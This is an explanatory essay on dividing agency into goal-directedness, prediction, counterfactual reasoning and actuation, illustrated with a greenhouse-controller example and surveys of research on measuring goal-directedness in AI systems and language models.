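# Agency as goal-directedness, prediction, counterfactual reasoning and actuation, and whether together they give general optimisation

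## The four capacities and other ways of dividing agency

In the broadest philosophical sense, an agent is anything with the capacity to act. Writers on artificial intelligence usually use the word more narrowly, for a system that receives information about its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal, such as a chess program or a person planning a holiday. An agent's environment is everything outside it that can affect it or respond to it. Its policy is the rule that maps what it has observed to what it does, which can be implemented as code or a trained neural network, for example.

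One way to divide agency is into four capacities. Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour revolves around bringing about some outcomes rather than others. Prediction is assigning probabilities to observations, given other observations. Counterfactual reasoning is working out what would happen, or would have happened, under different actions or events. Actuation is the set of channels through which the system's outputs change its environment.

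The division matters because a system that ranked outcomes, forecast well, worked out the effects of its options correctly and had strong means of acting could seemingly push almost any environment towards almost any goal. If so, the four capacities together amount to a general capability for optimisation, and leaving one out would make a system much weaker and perhaps much safer. This argument depends heavily on what exactly each capacity includes.

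### The decision rule

The four fit together in a rule from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose* (2024) sets out the ingredients in a plain form. An environment has a set of possible states, S. A utility function assigns a number to each state, u: S → ℝ, and a higher number marks a state that ranks higher for the agent. If the agent could be certain of the results of its actions, it would simply take the one that leads to the best state within reach. Without certainty it needs an average: multiply the utility of each outcome by the probability of that outcome, add up the products, and choose the action with the highest total. That total is the action's expected utility. (In *Math for AI safety* (2026), utility attaches to whole trajectories, the sequences of states through which the world passes. This leaves room for preferences about how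 things go along the way as well as how they end.)

Written out, the rule is

a* = argmax_a E[U(o) | do(a)] = argmax_a Σ_o P(o | do(a)) · U(o)

where a ranges over the actions open to the agent, o ranges over the possible outcomes, and argmax picks the action for which the sum is largest. Having found a*, the agent carries it out. The notation do(a) marks an action that someone sets from outside, overriding whatever would normally have determined it. P(o | do(a)) is an interventional prediction: the probability of the outcome if the agent makes a happen. It can differ a good deal from P(o | a), the probability of the outcome among the cases in which a happened to occur.

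Goal-directedness supplies U. Actuation supplies the list of actions over which a ranges, and also the final step, in which something in the world moves. The probability term takes two capacities. Suppose the outcome depends on some circumstance w that the action does not affect, such as the weather. Then

P(o | do(a)) = Σ_w P(w) · P(o | w, do(a)).

Prediction gives P(w), the probability of each kind of weather. Counterfactual reasoning gives both P(o | w, do(a)), the probability of each outcome if the agent takes action a in weather w, and the knowledge that choosing a does not change the weather.

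*Math for AI safety* has a similar pair of components. The agent's belief is a probability distribution over the hidden state of the world, given everything the agent has seen so far. A separate transition rule, T(z_{t+1} | z_t, a_t), gives the probability of the next state if the agent takes action a_t in state z_t. The rule may not match how the world behaves, and the paper's example is a pizza drone with a mislabelled map.

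The argmax notation also doesn't specify how to find the best option. Comparing the totals is trivial for two actions, but finding a good plan among a trillion is a separate problem, and none of the four capacities explicitly includes a way to solve it.

The parts of this scheme come from several literatures. The closest match to the rule itself is probably Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an encyclopedia entry on reasoning that chooses actions by their predicted outcomes and a preference among those outcomes. "Predicted" here has to cover both ordinary forecasting and the effects of one's own actions. A small example shows what goes wrong when a system can only do the forecasting.

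### A greenhouse controller

A controller opens and closes the vents of a greenhouse. Its goal is a lower indoor temperature, so let U be minus the temperature in degrees. It has no view of the weather and must set the vents anyway. Half of all days are hot. The indoor temperature depends on the weather and the vents:

| | Vents closed | Vents open |
|---|---|---|
| Hot day | 36 | 30 |
| Cool day | 22 | 18 |

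The controller also has records from the years when growers worked the vents by hand. The growers could see the sky, and they opened the vents on 90% of hot days and 10% of cool days.

If the controller opens the vents, the expected temperature is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 18 = 24 degrees. If it closes them, the expected temperature is 0.5 × 36 + 0.5 × 22 = 29 degrees. Under the rule, opening the vents has the higher expected utility, −24 compared with −29, so the motor opens them.

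Without goal-directedness, the two forecasts remain correct and the motor still works, but nothing ranks 24 degrees above 29. The controller might leave the vents alone or toss a coin each morning, which would give an average of 26.5 degrees. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Dung considers a robot that selects its movements at random. It can move and affect its surroundings without help, but its behaviour has no systematic purpose, and on Dung's account it is not an agent.

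Without actuation, the controller computes the right answer and shows "open" on a screen, but it can't move the vents. The temperature of the house still depends on the weather and the vents' current position. A grower who reads the screen and turns the handle will cool the house, but the grower has supplied the missing capacity. Dung compares this to locked-in syndrome. People who can communicate only with their eyes have goals, plans and reasons like anyone else's, but their agency is diminished because they can hardly affect the world except through others.

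The loss of counterfactual reasoning does more damage than either. Nine tenths of the days when growers opened the vents were hot, so the average temperature on open-vent days is 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 18 = 28.8 degrees. Only a tenth of the days with closed vents were hot, so their average is 0.1 × 36 + 0.9 × 22 = 23.4. These figures are correct as predictions, since anyone who learns that a grower opened the vents on some past day should expect that the house was warm. But a controller that used them in the decision rule in place of 24 and 29 would keep the vents shut to get 23.4 degrees and would actually get 29, which is worse than the coin would do.

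Prediction is harder to remove cleanly. Losing it does no harm in this greenhouse, because opening the vents lowers the temperature by six degrees on a hot day and by four on a cool one. A controller that didn't know how often hot days come would still be right to open them. Prediction starts to matter if the goal changes slightly, so that the crop does best at 25 degrees and U is minus the distance from 25. Open vents then miss the target by 5 degrees on hot days and 7 on cool ones, while closed vents miss it by 11 and 3. If half the days are hot, opening is better, with an average miss of 6 degrees against 7. If fewer than 40% are hot, closing is better. How much a missing capacity matters therefore depends on the goal and the environment, and an example in which a system manages without one is weak evidence about whether it could manage elsewhere.

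### Beliefs and desires

Much of this thinking about agency is older than computers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* traces the idea of intentional action back to Aristotle and Hume, and its present form to Elizabeth Anscombe's work of 1957 and Donald Davidson's of 1963. Both took the practical syllogism from Aristotle. This is a piece of reasoning in which the major premise corresponds to the agent's goal and the minor premise to the agent's view of how to attain it. Davidson read the premises as mental states, a desire and a belief. On the causal theory that grew out of his work, now the standard theory in the field, a movement is an intentional action if the right mental states cause it in the right way. A grower acts intentionally when they turn the handle because they want a cooler house and believe that open vents will cool it, but not when they knock the handle while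 falling.

Desire corresponds to U in the decision rule and belief to the probabilities. Liljeholm (2021), in *Agency and goal-directed choice*, works out the correspondence for psychological models of choice. Early models measured the link between an action and a reward r as a difference of two conditional probabilities,

ΔP = p(r | a) − p(r | not a).

Later ones, which psychologists took over from computer science, compute a value for each action a in each state s:

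Q(s, a) = Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) · [r(s′) + γ · max_a′ Q(s′, a′)].

T is the probability that the action leads to state s′, r(s′) is the reward in that state, and γ discounts rewards that arrive later. Liljeholm maps reward to desire. She maps means-end belief (the belief that this action will bring about that end) to either ΔP or the probability of choosing the action, which the later models derive from the action's relative value.

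Liljeholm adds that neither model explains how anyone learns what causes what, since neither deals with confounding, in which a third factor drives both the action and the outcome. In the greenhouse example, let r be a day on which the house stays below 25 degrees. The vents make no difference to r, because hot days end up above 25 degrees and cool days below it whether the vents are open or closed. Yet in the records p(r | open) is 0.1 and p(r | closed) is 0.9, so ΔP is −0.8, which looks like a powerful effect. The philosopher Jennifer Hornsby, whom Liljeholm discusses, has made a related complaint about the belief-desire picture. A false belief can be a good reason for acting, so an account in terms of belief and desire still has to explain how agents come to know which means really work. The word "belief" covers both prediction and counterfactual reasoning, though an agent can have one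 without the other.

There is also a case for keeping the probabilities separate from the utilities. Someone who is equally hungry and thirsty puts the same value on an action that yields food and an action that yields water. Action values alone don't distinguish this person's situation from that of someone whose two actions have identical effects. Liljeholm therefore proposes measuring instrumental divergence, which is how far apart the outcome distributions of the available actions are, regardless of how desirable the outcomes are. For the greenhouse, instrumental divergence is log 2, the highest value possible with two actions, because no temperature occurs both with the vents open and with them closed. It would still be log 2 if the controller had no goal.

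Another objection to the belief-desire picture is that an intention is more than a desire plus a belief. Many philosophers now hold this view, following Michael Bratman's 1987 work, because intentions have their own role in long-term planning and in guiding an action once it is under way. Engineers arrived at a similar division. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) treats the belief-desire-intention architecture as the most widely used design for deliberating agents. This architecture represents beliefs, desires and intentions internally, and pairs a planner with a world model, an internal representation from which the program can compute how the environment would respond to its actions.

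The opposite objection is that the picture demands too much, because some simple organisms seem to be agents of a kind without having any mental representations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that defenders of the standard theory can accept this by treating the theory as an account of intentional agency only. The four capacities avoid part of the dispute, since a system can have each of them to some degree and none requires a mind in the ordinary sense.

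### Published divisions compared

How many parts people divide agency into depends a good deal on their purpose. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues use only one, interpreting agency as goal-directedness, which means acting as if trying to direct the world in a particular direction.

In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) divide agency into three pillars: affordances (the actions available to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. They work at LawZero, which aims to build a highly intelligent system with few affordances and no goals, and the division suits that aim. Each pillar is a matter of degree, and they start from the premise that removing any one substantially reduces the risk. Intelligence includes learning, memory and inference, so it covers both forecasting the weather and working out what the vents would do.

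One four-part division of agency suits systems that engineers assemble from separate components. Its parts are goals, implementation capacity (another name for actuation), situational awareness and planning capacity. This looks very similar to the four capacities, but the line between situational awareness and planning capacity differs from the one between prediction and counterfactual reasoning. Situational awareness includes knowing how to reach a goal, so it covers both the fact that open vents cool the house and the fact that half of days are hot. Planning capacity is the ability to use such knowledge and a goal to make a choice.

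Dung's account has five dimensions, and a system's positions on them make up its agency profile. A system is minimally goal-directed if it reaches certain states in many different situations and maintains them against disturbance. Bacteria, unlike pocket calculators, meet this condition. Autonomy is the ability to start behaving without a prompt and, at higher levels, to rely more on learning than on built-in knowledge. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without going through someone else. Planning requires a learned sensitivity to the value of intermediate steps. Intentionality is the ability to act for reasons, and Dung proposes that this requires beliefs and the capacity to reflect on them. Goal-directedness is basic because the other four dimensions describe ways of pursuing goals. The dimensions are otherwise independent, so there may be no answer to which of two systems is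 "more" of an agent.

A list of six traits serves to judge how goal-directed an advanced AI system would be:

- self-awareness, an understanding that the system is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world;
- planning, the consideration of many possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones;
- consequentialism, choice among plans by the value of their outcomes;
- scale, sensitivity to effects that are distant in space or time;
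- coherence, internal unity behind a single plan;
- flexibility, the ability to revise a plan as circumstances change.

Each trait is a spectrum. Most of them subdivide what the four-part scheme calls goal-directedness, and the list omits actuation. The list is useful for distinguishing systems that cruder schemes group together. A question-answering program might lack planning or consequentialism and still answer very hard questions.

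The Dovetail research group's *Agent* divides an agent's structure into five parts: a boundary with the environment, input and output channels, a world model, a representation of values, and a mechanism, such as search or planning, that uses the values and the model to choose actions. The group considers every part essential but does not expect the parts to be clearly separated. For example, a real system's world model may be mixed up with its planning strategy.

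| Division | Parts | Does it separate prediction from counterfactual reasoning? | Does it include perception? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four capacities | goal-directedness, prediction, counterfactual reasoning, actuation | Yes | Only as the observations that prediction starts from |
| Division for assembled systems | goals, implementation capacity, situational awareness, planning capacity | No; situational awareness holds both kinds of knowledge | Within situational awareness |
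| Fornasiere and colleagues (LawZero) | affordances, goal-directedness, intelligence | No; intelligence covers both | Not as a part |
| Dung | goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning, intentionality | Not as dimensions | Not as a dimension |
| Six traits | self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence, flexibility | Partly, through self-awareness | No |
| *Agent* (Dovetail) | boundary, channels, world model, values, choice mechanism | No; the world model covers both | Yes, as input channels |

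Most of these lists don't distinguish prediction from counterfactual reasoning, the distinction that determined whether the greenhouse ran at 24 degrees or 29. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) does include it. The paper gives three conditions for agency: action generation, an outcome model and adaptation. It grades the outcome model from association through intervention to counterfactuals. A controller that worked only from the growers' records would be at the association grade.

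Two of the other accounts come close to the distinction but do not draw it. Within goal-directedness, Dung contrasts habitual control, which learns the value of actions directly, with goal-directed control, which represents the value of outcomes and how they depend on actions, and then calculates. Interventional prediction requires a representation of how outcomes depend on actions, but the definition does not exclude a system that learns this dependence from confounded records. The trait of self-awareness matters for a similar reason. An AI system that learned only from third-person descriptions might have an excellent model of the world that leaves out its own outputs. It could forecast almost anything, but it would have no variable for its own actions to put inside do( ).

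Some proposed criteria do not correspond to anything in the decision rule. *Active Inference* (2026) includes explainability, an observer's ability to explain what a system does as the effect of its mental states and its understanding of the world. Explainability may be desirable in a machine, but encrypting the greenhouse controller's code would make the controller much harder to explain without changing the temperature of the greenhouse.

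Perception is a better candidate for a fifth capacity. The four-part scheme has no separate place for it: prediction conditions on observations, which something else has to provide. *Feedback is central to agency* divides agency into perception and planning, and treats beliefs as a by-product of that division. The reason for the split is computational. A system that searched jointly over hypotheses about the world and plans of action would need to keep all its past sensor data and search a space of every hypothesis-plan pair, which is a million pairs for a thousand hypotheses and a thousand plans.

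In the greenhouse example, how much a sensor helps depends on the goal. If the goal is simply a lower temperature, seeing the sky doesn't help, because opening the vents is best in any weather. If the goal is 25 degrees, a controller that can't see the weather takes the same action every day and misses by an average of 6 degrees. Seeing the weather lets it open the vents on hot days and close them on cool ones, which reduces the average miss to 4 degrees.

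## Goal-directedness

The greenhouse controller has a goal because the example specified a utility function U for it. Most systems, including bacteria and trained neural networks, come with no stated utility function, so anyone who claims that one of them has a goal needs to explain what would make the claim true. Daniel Dennett's intentional stance ties goals to the prediction of behaviour. A causal test checks whether the behaviour would change if its effects changed, and an information-theoretic measure quantifies Dennett's idea.

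### The intentional stance

Dennett, a philosopher of mind, set out the idea at length in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). To take the intentional stance towards a system is to credit it with beliefs and desires, work out what a rational agent would do given them, and predict that the system will do it. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) read this as the instrumentalist view that we may ascribe a goal to a system to the extent that doing so helps predict its behaviour.

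Knowing two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions helps us infer the third. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives the example of a dog near unattended food. If we assume the dog wants to eat the food, we can predict what it will do from its beliefs about the food, or infer those beliefs from what it does.

How useful the stance is depends on what other descriptions are available. If a physical description predicts the same behaviour just as easily, attributing goals to the system adds nothing. Two observers who know different amounts about a machine could therefore reasonably disagree about whether it has a goal.

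### The adaptation test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) also starts from Dennett, who described agents as moved by reasons. A system that acts for the sake of an outcome would act differently if it knew that its actions led to a different outcome. The paper therefore defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably charge a different price if it found out that customers had become more sensitive to price.

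The paper's worked example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is in the right square 90% of the time and in the left square otherwise. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. If an experimenter instead puts the cheese in the right square only 10% of the time, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse trying to get the cheese starts choosing left once it has had enough trials to notice. It would also start choosing left if the cheese stayed where it was but the ice got so bad that the mouse slipped three times in four.

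The mouse must have a chance to notice that the world has changed. If the experimenter changes it after the mouse has settled on a policy and doesn't let the mouse find out, even a strongly goal-directed mouse will behave as before.

Further interventions can show whether an agent values an outcome for its own sake. Suppose the experimenter gives the mouse cheese wherever it ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting its choices to the state of the ice, it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese.

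### The maximum-entropy measure

The adaptation test shows whether a system is goal-directed, but not to what degree. MacDermott and colleagues measure the degree by comparing two predictions of the system's choices, one assuming that it pursues U and the other that it picks at random. The more accurate the first prediction is relative to the second, the more goal-directed the system is.

To make this work they need a model of what pursuing U looks like at every level of skill, since otherwise only perfect agents would count. For each level of expected utility that some policy could reach, they take the most random policy that reaches it. Entropy is the measure of randomness here, which gives the method its name, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Let M_U be the set of these model policies. The goal-directedness of a policy π with respect to U is

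MEG_U(π) = max_{m ∈ M_U} E_π[ Σ_D ( ln m(D | pa_D) − ln(1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

where D ranges over the system's decisions, pa_D is the information available at each decision, |dom(D)| is the number of options, and E_π is an average over what the system actually does. The term ln m(D | pa_D) scores the predictions of a model policy, and ln(1/|dom(D)|) scores a blind guess. For a single decision, the model policies have the form

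m(a) = e^{β·E[U | do(a)]} / Σ_a′ e^{β·E[U | do(a′)]}

with one adjustable number, β. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the better action becomes more and more likely.

In the original greenhouse, opening the vents has an expected utility of −24 and closing them −29. If a controller always opens them, a model policy with infinite β predicts this with probability 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the controller's goal-directedness is 0 − ln(1/2) = ln 2, or 0.69 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). If a controller opens the vents 80% of the time, the best model also gives opening a probability of 0.8, which requires a β of about 0.28. The average log-probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, so the goal-directedness is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A controller that chooses by tossing a coin has a goal-directedness of 0.

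Going from perfect to 80% therefore lowers the score by almost three quarters. A controller that opens the vents only 20% of the time also scores 0.19, because the measure allows a negative β. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a policy that reliably minimises U is no more likely to be an accident than one that maximises it. The score can be made negative for policies that do worse than random, to distinguish the two cases.

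MacDermott and colleagues prove that doubling U or adding a constant to it doesn't change the score. They also prove that a system scores zero for anything it can't affect, so the greenhouse controller has no goal-directedness towards the weather. The highest possible score is the sum of ln|dom(D)| over all decisions, so larger problems allow higher scores. A controller that gets the vents right every day for a year could reach 253 nats. It would score higher than a controller observed for one day because there is far more evidence that its behaviour is no accident, not because it pursues cool air more strongly.

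If U is unknown, one can search a class of utility functions and report the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues measured goal-directedness with U known and with U unknown in a small simulated grid, where an agent has to reach a corner without falling off a cliff while wind sometimes blows it off course. They widened the goal from one square to four and scored the best policy each time. The score for the official goal fell as the goal became easier, since more policies do well on an easy goal and success is weaker evidence of trying. The score with U unknown stayed high because the best policy heads for the nearest goal squares, so it looks strongly directed at those squares in particular.

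The search has to exclude the system's own actions, because any deterministic policy is perfectly goal-directed towards doing exactly what it does. Measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would therefore reveal very little.

### A thermostat, a rock and a chess engine

A thermostat switches a heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. Someone who takes the intentional stance and treats it as wanting 20 degrees will predict its behaviour correctly. But the rule "on below 20, off above" is just as short and makes the same predictions, so attributing a want to the thermostat adds almost nothing. Under the maximum-entropy measure, the thermostat gets the maximum score, 0.69 nats per decision, for keeping the room near 20 degrees.

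The thermostat fails the adaptation test. Kenton and colleagues imagine someone changing the heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold. However, designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues think that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. The altered heater also exposes a weakness of the maximum-entropy measure, because the thermostat's unsigned score is still 0.69 even though it now does the worst possible thing at every decision.

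Kenton and colleagues' rock happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. It reduces the flow of water as well as any rock could, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent. The intentional stance adds nothing to the prediction from physics that the rock will stay put. The rock's maximum-entropy score depends on how the analyst sets up the problem. If the rock has only one option, its score is ln 1 = 0. But if the analyst treats the rock's size as a decision among eight possible sizes, of which exactly one blocks the pipe best, the rock scores ln 8, or 2.08 nats, three times as much as the thermostat. The formula doesn't rule out this setup, so the analyst has to know already that a rock doesn't choose its size.

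The intentional stance is useful for predicting a chess engine. Hardly anyone could predict a strong engine's play by tracing its code, but anyone can predict that it will take a free queen and will probably beat them. Suppose a position has 30 legal moves, ten of which win, and let U be 1 for a winning move and 0 otherwise. An engine that only plays winning moves scores ln 30 − ln 10 = 1.10 nats on the maximum-entropy measure. In practice, nobody could compute the measure for a whole game, because that would require knowing which moves win.

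The engine's design determines whether it passes the adaptation test. An engine that searches through future positions will play differently if someone updates its rules so that pawns can move backwards, but a neural network that maps positions straight to moves, with its weights fixed after training, won't. Even for the searching engine, it's debatable whether updating the rules informs the old engine or creates a new one. MacDermott and colleagues object to the test on similar grounds. The test relies on a distinction between ordinary variables and "mechanisms", which determine how the variables depend on each other, but the definition doesn't specify which variables are mechanisms. Their measure was partly an attempt to avoid this arbitrariness, although choosing the decisions and targets reintroduces some of it.

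### Competence and reward

A beginner at chess may want to win as much as a grandmaster does, but the maximum-entropy measure of goal-directedness doesn't fully separate wanting from ability. Suppose a greenhouse controller always sends the command to open the vents, but a faulty motor reverses one command in five. The controller scores 0.69 nats when measured at the command but only 0.19 when measured at the vents, and the motor causes the difference of 0.5 nats.

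Having a goal is also different from having been trained on a reward. In reinforcement learning, a training process adjusts a policy so that it earns more of some numerical signal. Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent but generally not the policy that comes out of it, because the process would have produced a different policy in a different environment and the finished policy no longer changes. (This depends on what the policy can take in. A language model with fixed weights that reads that one of its tools now works differently, and uses it differently as a result, arguably does adapt.)

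Even if a trained policy has a goal, that goal need not be the reward. Suppose a greenhouse controller trains for a season on a reward for low temperatures and learns to open the vents every day. Its behaviour fits the goal of a cool greenhouse and the goal of open vents equally well, and both would have earned the same reward. The two goals would lead to different actions only when the outside air is hotter than the air inside, because opening the vents would then heat the greenhouse. MacDermott and colleagues call goals spurious if they predict behaviour only under particular conditions, and their own measure can't detect spurious goals while those conditions last. A system can also have a goal without any reward or training, as when a programmer writes a chess engine that plays to win.

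### The goal-directedness of language models

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate willingness from ability by experiment. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. In symbols,

GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_π0]) / (max_{π′ ∈ Π_c} E[R_π′] − E[R_π0])

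R_π is the model's total reward on the task, R_π0 is the reward from acting at random, and Π_c is the set of policies available to a system with the model's level of ability. The score is 1 for a model that makes full use of its abilities, even if it does the task badly, and 0 for one that earns the same reward as acting at random.

All the tasks involved stacking simulated blocks. Each block was between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the models could measure it any number of times, with random errors of about 10%. For an 8-centimetre block, one reading is typically off by 0.8 centimetres. Averaging nine readings reduces this to about 0.27 centimetres.

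| Task | What the model had to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks, then build the tallest possible tower of two | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | With the heights given, divide the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible | Thinking of configurations, evaluating them, selecting the best |
| Plan and execute | Find such a division and build it, with a 20% chance that an action goes wrong and a 20% chance of a distracting Wikipedia excerpt | The same, plus building a given configuration |
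| Combined | The same again, but with the heights unknown | All of the above |

Everitt and colleagues first tested each ability on its own. They then ran 10,000 simulations per task and setting to work out how well the model would do on the full task if it performed every step as well as it had in isolation. Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two of four blocks. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the two tallest make one of 17. If the simulations show that a model with this one's measuring ability should manage 16.8, but it manages 16.2, it has gained 1.2 centimetres over random choice out of an expected 1.8. Its goal-directedness is 1.2/1.8, or 0.67.

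Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic attempted each task and subtask 30 times, with three, four and five blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall was small enough that it might not be real. Every model took far fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and continued without doing so. One of its readings was 11.32 centimetres, more than any block's true height, and it built a poor pair of towers.

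Other results also showed a difference between ability and goal-directedness. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a given configuration, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan it. The ranking of the models stayed roughly the same across all four tasks, which suggests that the experiments measured a fairly stable trait. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but neither effect explains the main shortfall. Another possible explanation is that models get worse as a conversation gets longer. To test this, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the steps one by one in a single long conversation. The models generally did better than on the full task, so length can't be the whole explanation.

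The method also measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short, so a model that stops measuring early could be pursuing brevity very effectively. The study covers only one toy environment and leaves out models that reason at length before answering, because they kept inventing the environment's replies. The newest of the eight models dates from February 2025, so the rankings now matter less than the method.

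### Reading goals off behaviour

All of this assumes that an observer can tell which goal a system has, or can at least test one candidate at a time. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that even knowing what a system would do in every situation isn't enough to determine its goal. The paper divides the system into a reward function R, which represents its goal, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the system's rationality, mistakes and biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). For any policy π and any reward function R, some planner produces π from R, because there is always a planner that produces π whatever reward function it gets.

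The greenhouse controller's policy is to open the vents every day. These pairs all produce it:

- a planner that picks the best action, with a reward for low temperatures;
- a planner that picks the worst action, with a reward for high temperatures;
- a planner that opens the vents regardless, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for opening the vents and 0 for closing them.

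More years of records won't help distinguish the four pairs, since all of them fit perfectly. The difference matters to an engineer installing a better controller to serve the same goal. Depending on the pair, the new controller should keep the house cool, keep it hot, do anything at all, or keep the vents open in all conditions. Regret is the amount by which a policy falls short of the best one for a given reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever policy the engineer chooses, some reward function compatible with the evidence gives it at least half of the worst possible regret.

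The planner isn't the only source of ambiguity. Beliefs and values can trade off against each other even in a perfectly rational system, because the decision rule only uses their product. Take a controller that thinks hot and cool days are equally likely but gives double weight to whatever happens on hot days. It scores an action a as

1/2 × 2 × U(a, hot) + 1/2 × 1 × U(a, cool) = U(a, hot) + 1/2 × U(a, cool).

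A controller with equal weights that thinks two thirds of days are hot scores it as

2/3 × U(a, hot) + 1/3 × U(a, cool).

The upper total is always 1.5 times the lower one, so the two controllers rank every option in the same order. With the target of 25 degrees, for example, the weighted misses under the lopsided values are 8.5 for open vents and 12.5 for closed ones. Under the lopsided beliefs they are 5.67 and 8.33, so both controllers open the vents.

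New evidence doesn't help us tell the two controllers apart. If a weather forecast triples the odds of a hot day against a cool one, it does so for both controllers, and they still agree. A bet on the weather could distinguish them, but only if we assume that a win is worth as much on a hot day as on a cool one, which is an assumption about values. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* raises the same problem for AI systems, where goals and beliefs are both uncertain, so two of the three parts of Dennett's triad are missing.

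### Preferences written as predictions

Active inference, a theory that comes from neuroscience, seems to go further and merge the two. An agent in this theory has a model of how hidden states of the world produce its observations. Its preferences are also probabilities. As *Active Inference* explains, the agent has no reward function, and instead gives a high prior probability to the observations it favours. It then chooses the policy with the lowest expected free energy, which for an action a comes to

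G(a) = −E[ln P̃(o) | do(a)] − (expected information gain)

where P̃ is the distribution over favoured observations, and the information gain is how much the agent expects to learn about the hidden states.

Any utility function fits this form if P̃(o) is proportional to e^{U(o)}. If U is minus the temperature, the greenhouse controller's P̃ gives 18 degrees about 55 times the probability of 22. The average of ln P̃ is −24 with the vents open and −29 with them closed, apart from a shared constant. The indoor temperature reveals the weather equally well either way, so the information gain is the same for both. The controller therefore opens the vents, as it did under the ordinary decision rule.

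The greenhouse controller still needs separate distributions for the temperatures it expects and those it prefers, although some people have concluded that a mind could consist entirely of expectations and so needs no desires. Its forecast for open vents is 30 degrees or 18 with equal probability, while P̃ represents its preferences. If it had only P̃, it would confidently forecast a cool house on a scorching day and have no reason to adjust the vents. The distributions also respond differently to a surprise. A reading of 36 degrees should change the controller's beliefs about the weather, but it should leave P̃ unchanged and lead the controller to move the vents. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit, because beliefs should fit the world, while desires are for making the world fit them. *Active Inference* explicitly keeps beliefs and preferences apart for this reason. The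 theory therefore keeps the distinction between goals and predictions but expresses it in a new notation. Its main addition to the decision rule is the value it places on information.

### Assumptions, interventions and looking inside

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation of a system's behaviour doesn't identify its goal. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any such pair determines a policy, so the policy can't take much more code than the simplest pair that produces it. Given the policy, a few extra lines are enough to specify a planner that always follows it and a reward of zero. This empty explanation is therefore about as short as any explanation can be. It works even for a chess engine, with the complete engine inside the planner and a reward of zero. Reversing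 the signs of both planner and reward also takes only a few lines and leaves the policy unchanged, so simplicity can't be used to distinguish a system's goal from its exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation of human behaviour that people would find reasonable is longer than the empty one, since it has to specify exactly how people go wrong. This is a conjecture, with weaker support than their proof about the empty explanations. But people judge each other's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that a machine inferring human preferences would need some of these built in, because it can't get them from observation alone.

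The assumptions may not need to be strong. Assuming that a system achieves its goal more often than the opposite would rule out the interpretation in which the greenhouse controller has heat as its goal and always picks the worst action. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes only that a world model guides the agent's behaviour, and derives bounds on what the agent will do in environments where nobody has observed it. Such bounds may be enough for safety purposes, even if several goals remain possible.

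Interventions can also rule out some explanations of a system's behaviour. Suppose an engineer rewires the greenhouse so that the command "open" closes the vents, and lets the controller learn this. A controller that seeks low temperatures will switch commands, but one that opens regardless, or gets its reward from the command itself, will not. This is the adaptation test again, and it separates systems that track an outcome from those that produce it by habit or accident. It can't rule out the perverse controller that seeks heat and picks the worst action, because that controller also switches commands. It also doesn't help with the trade-off between beliefs and values, where both controllers respond to every change in the same way.

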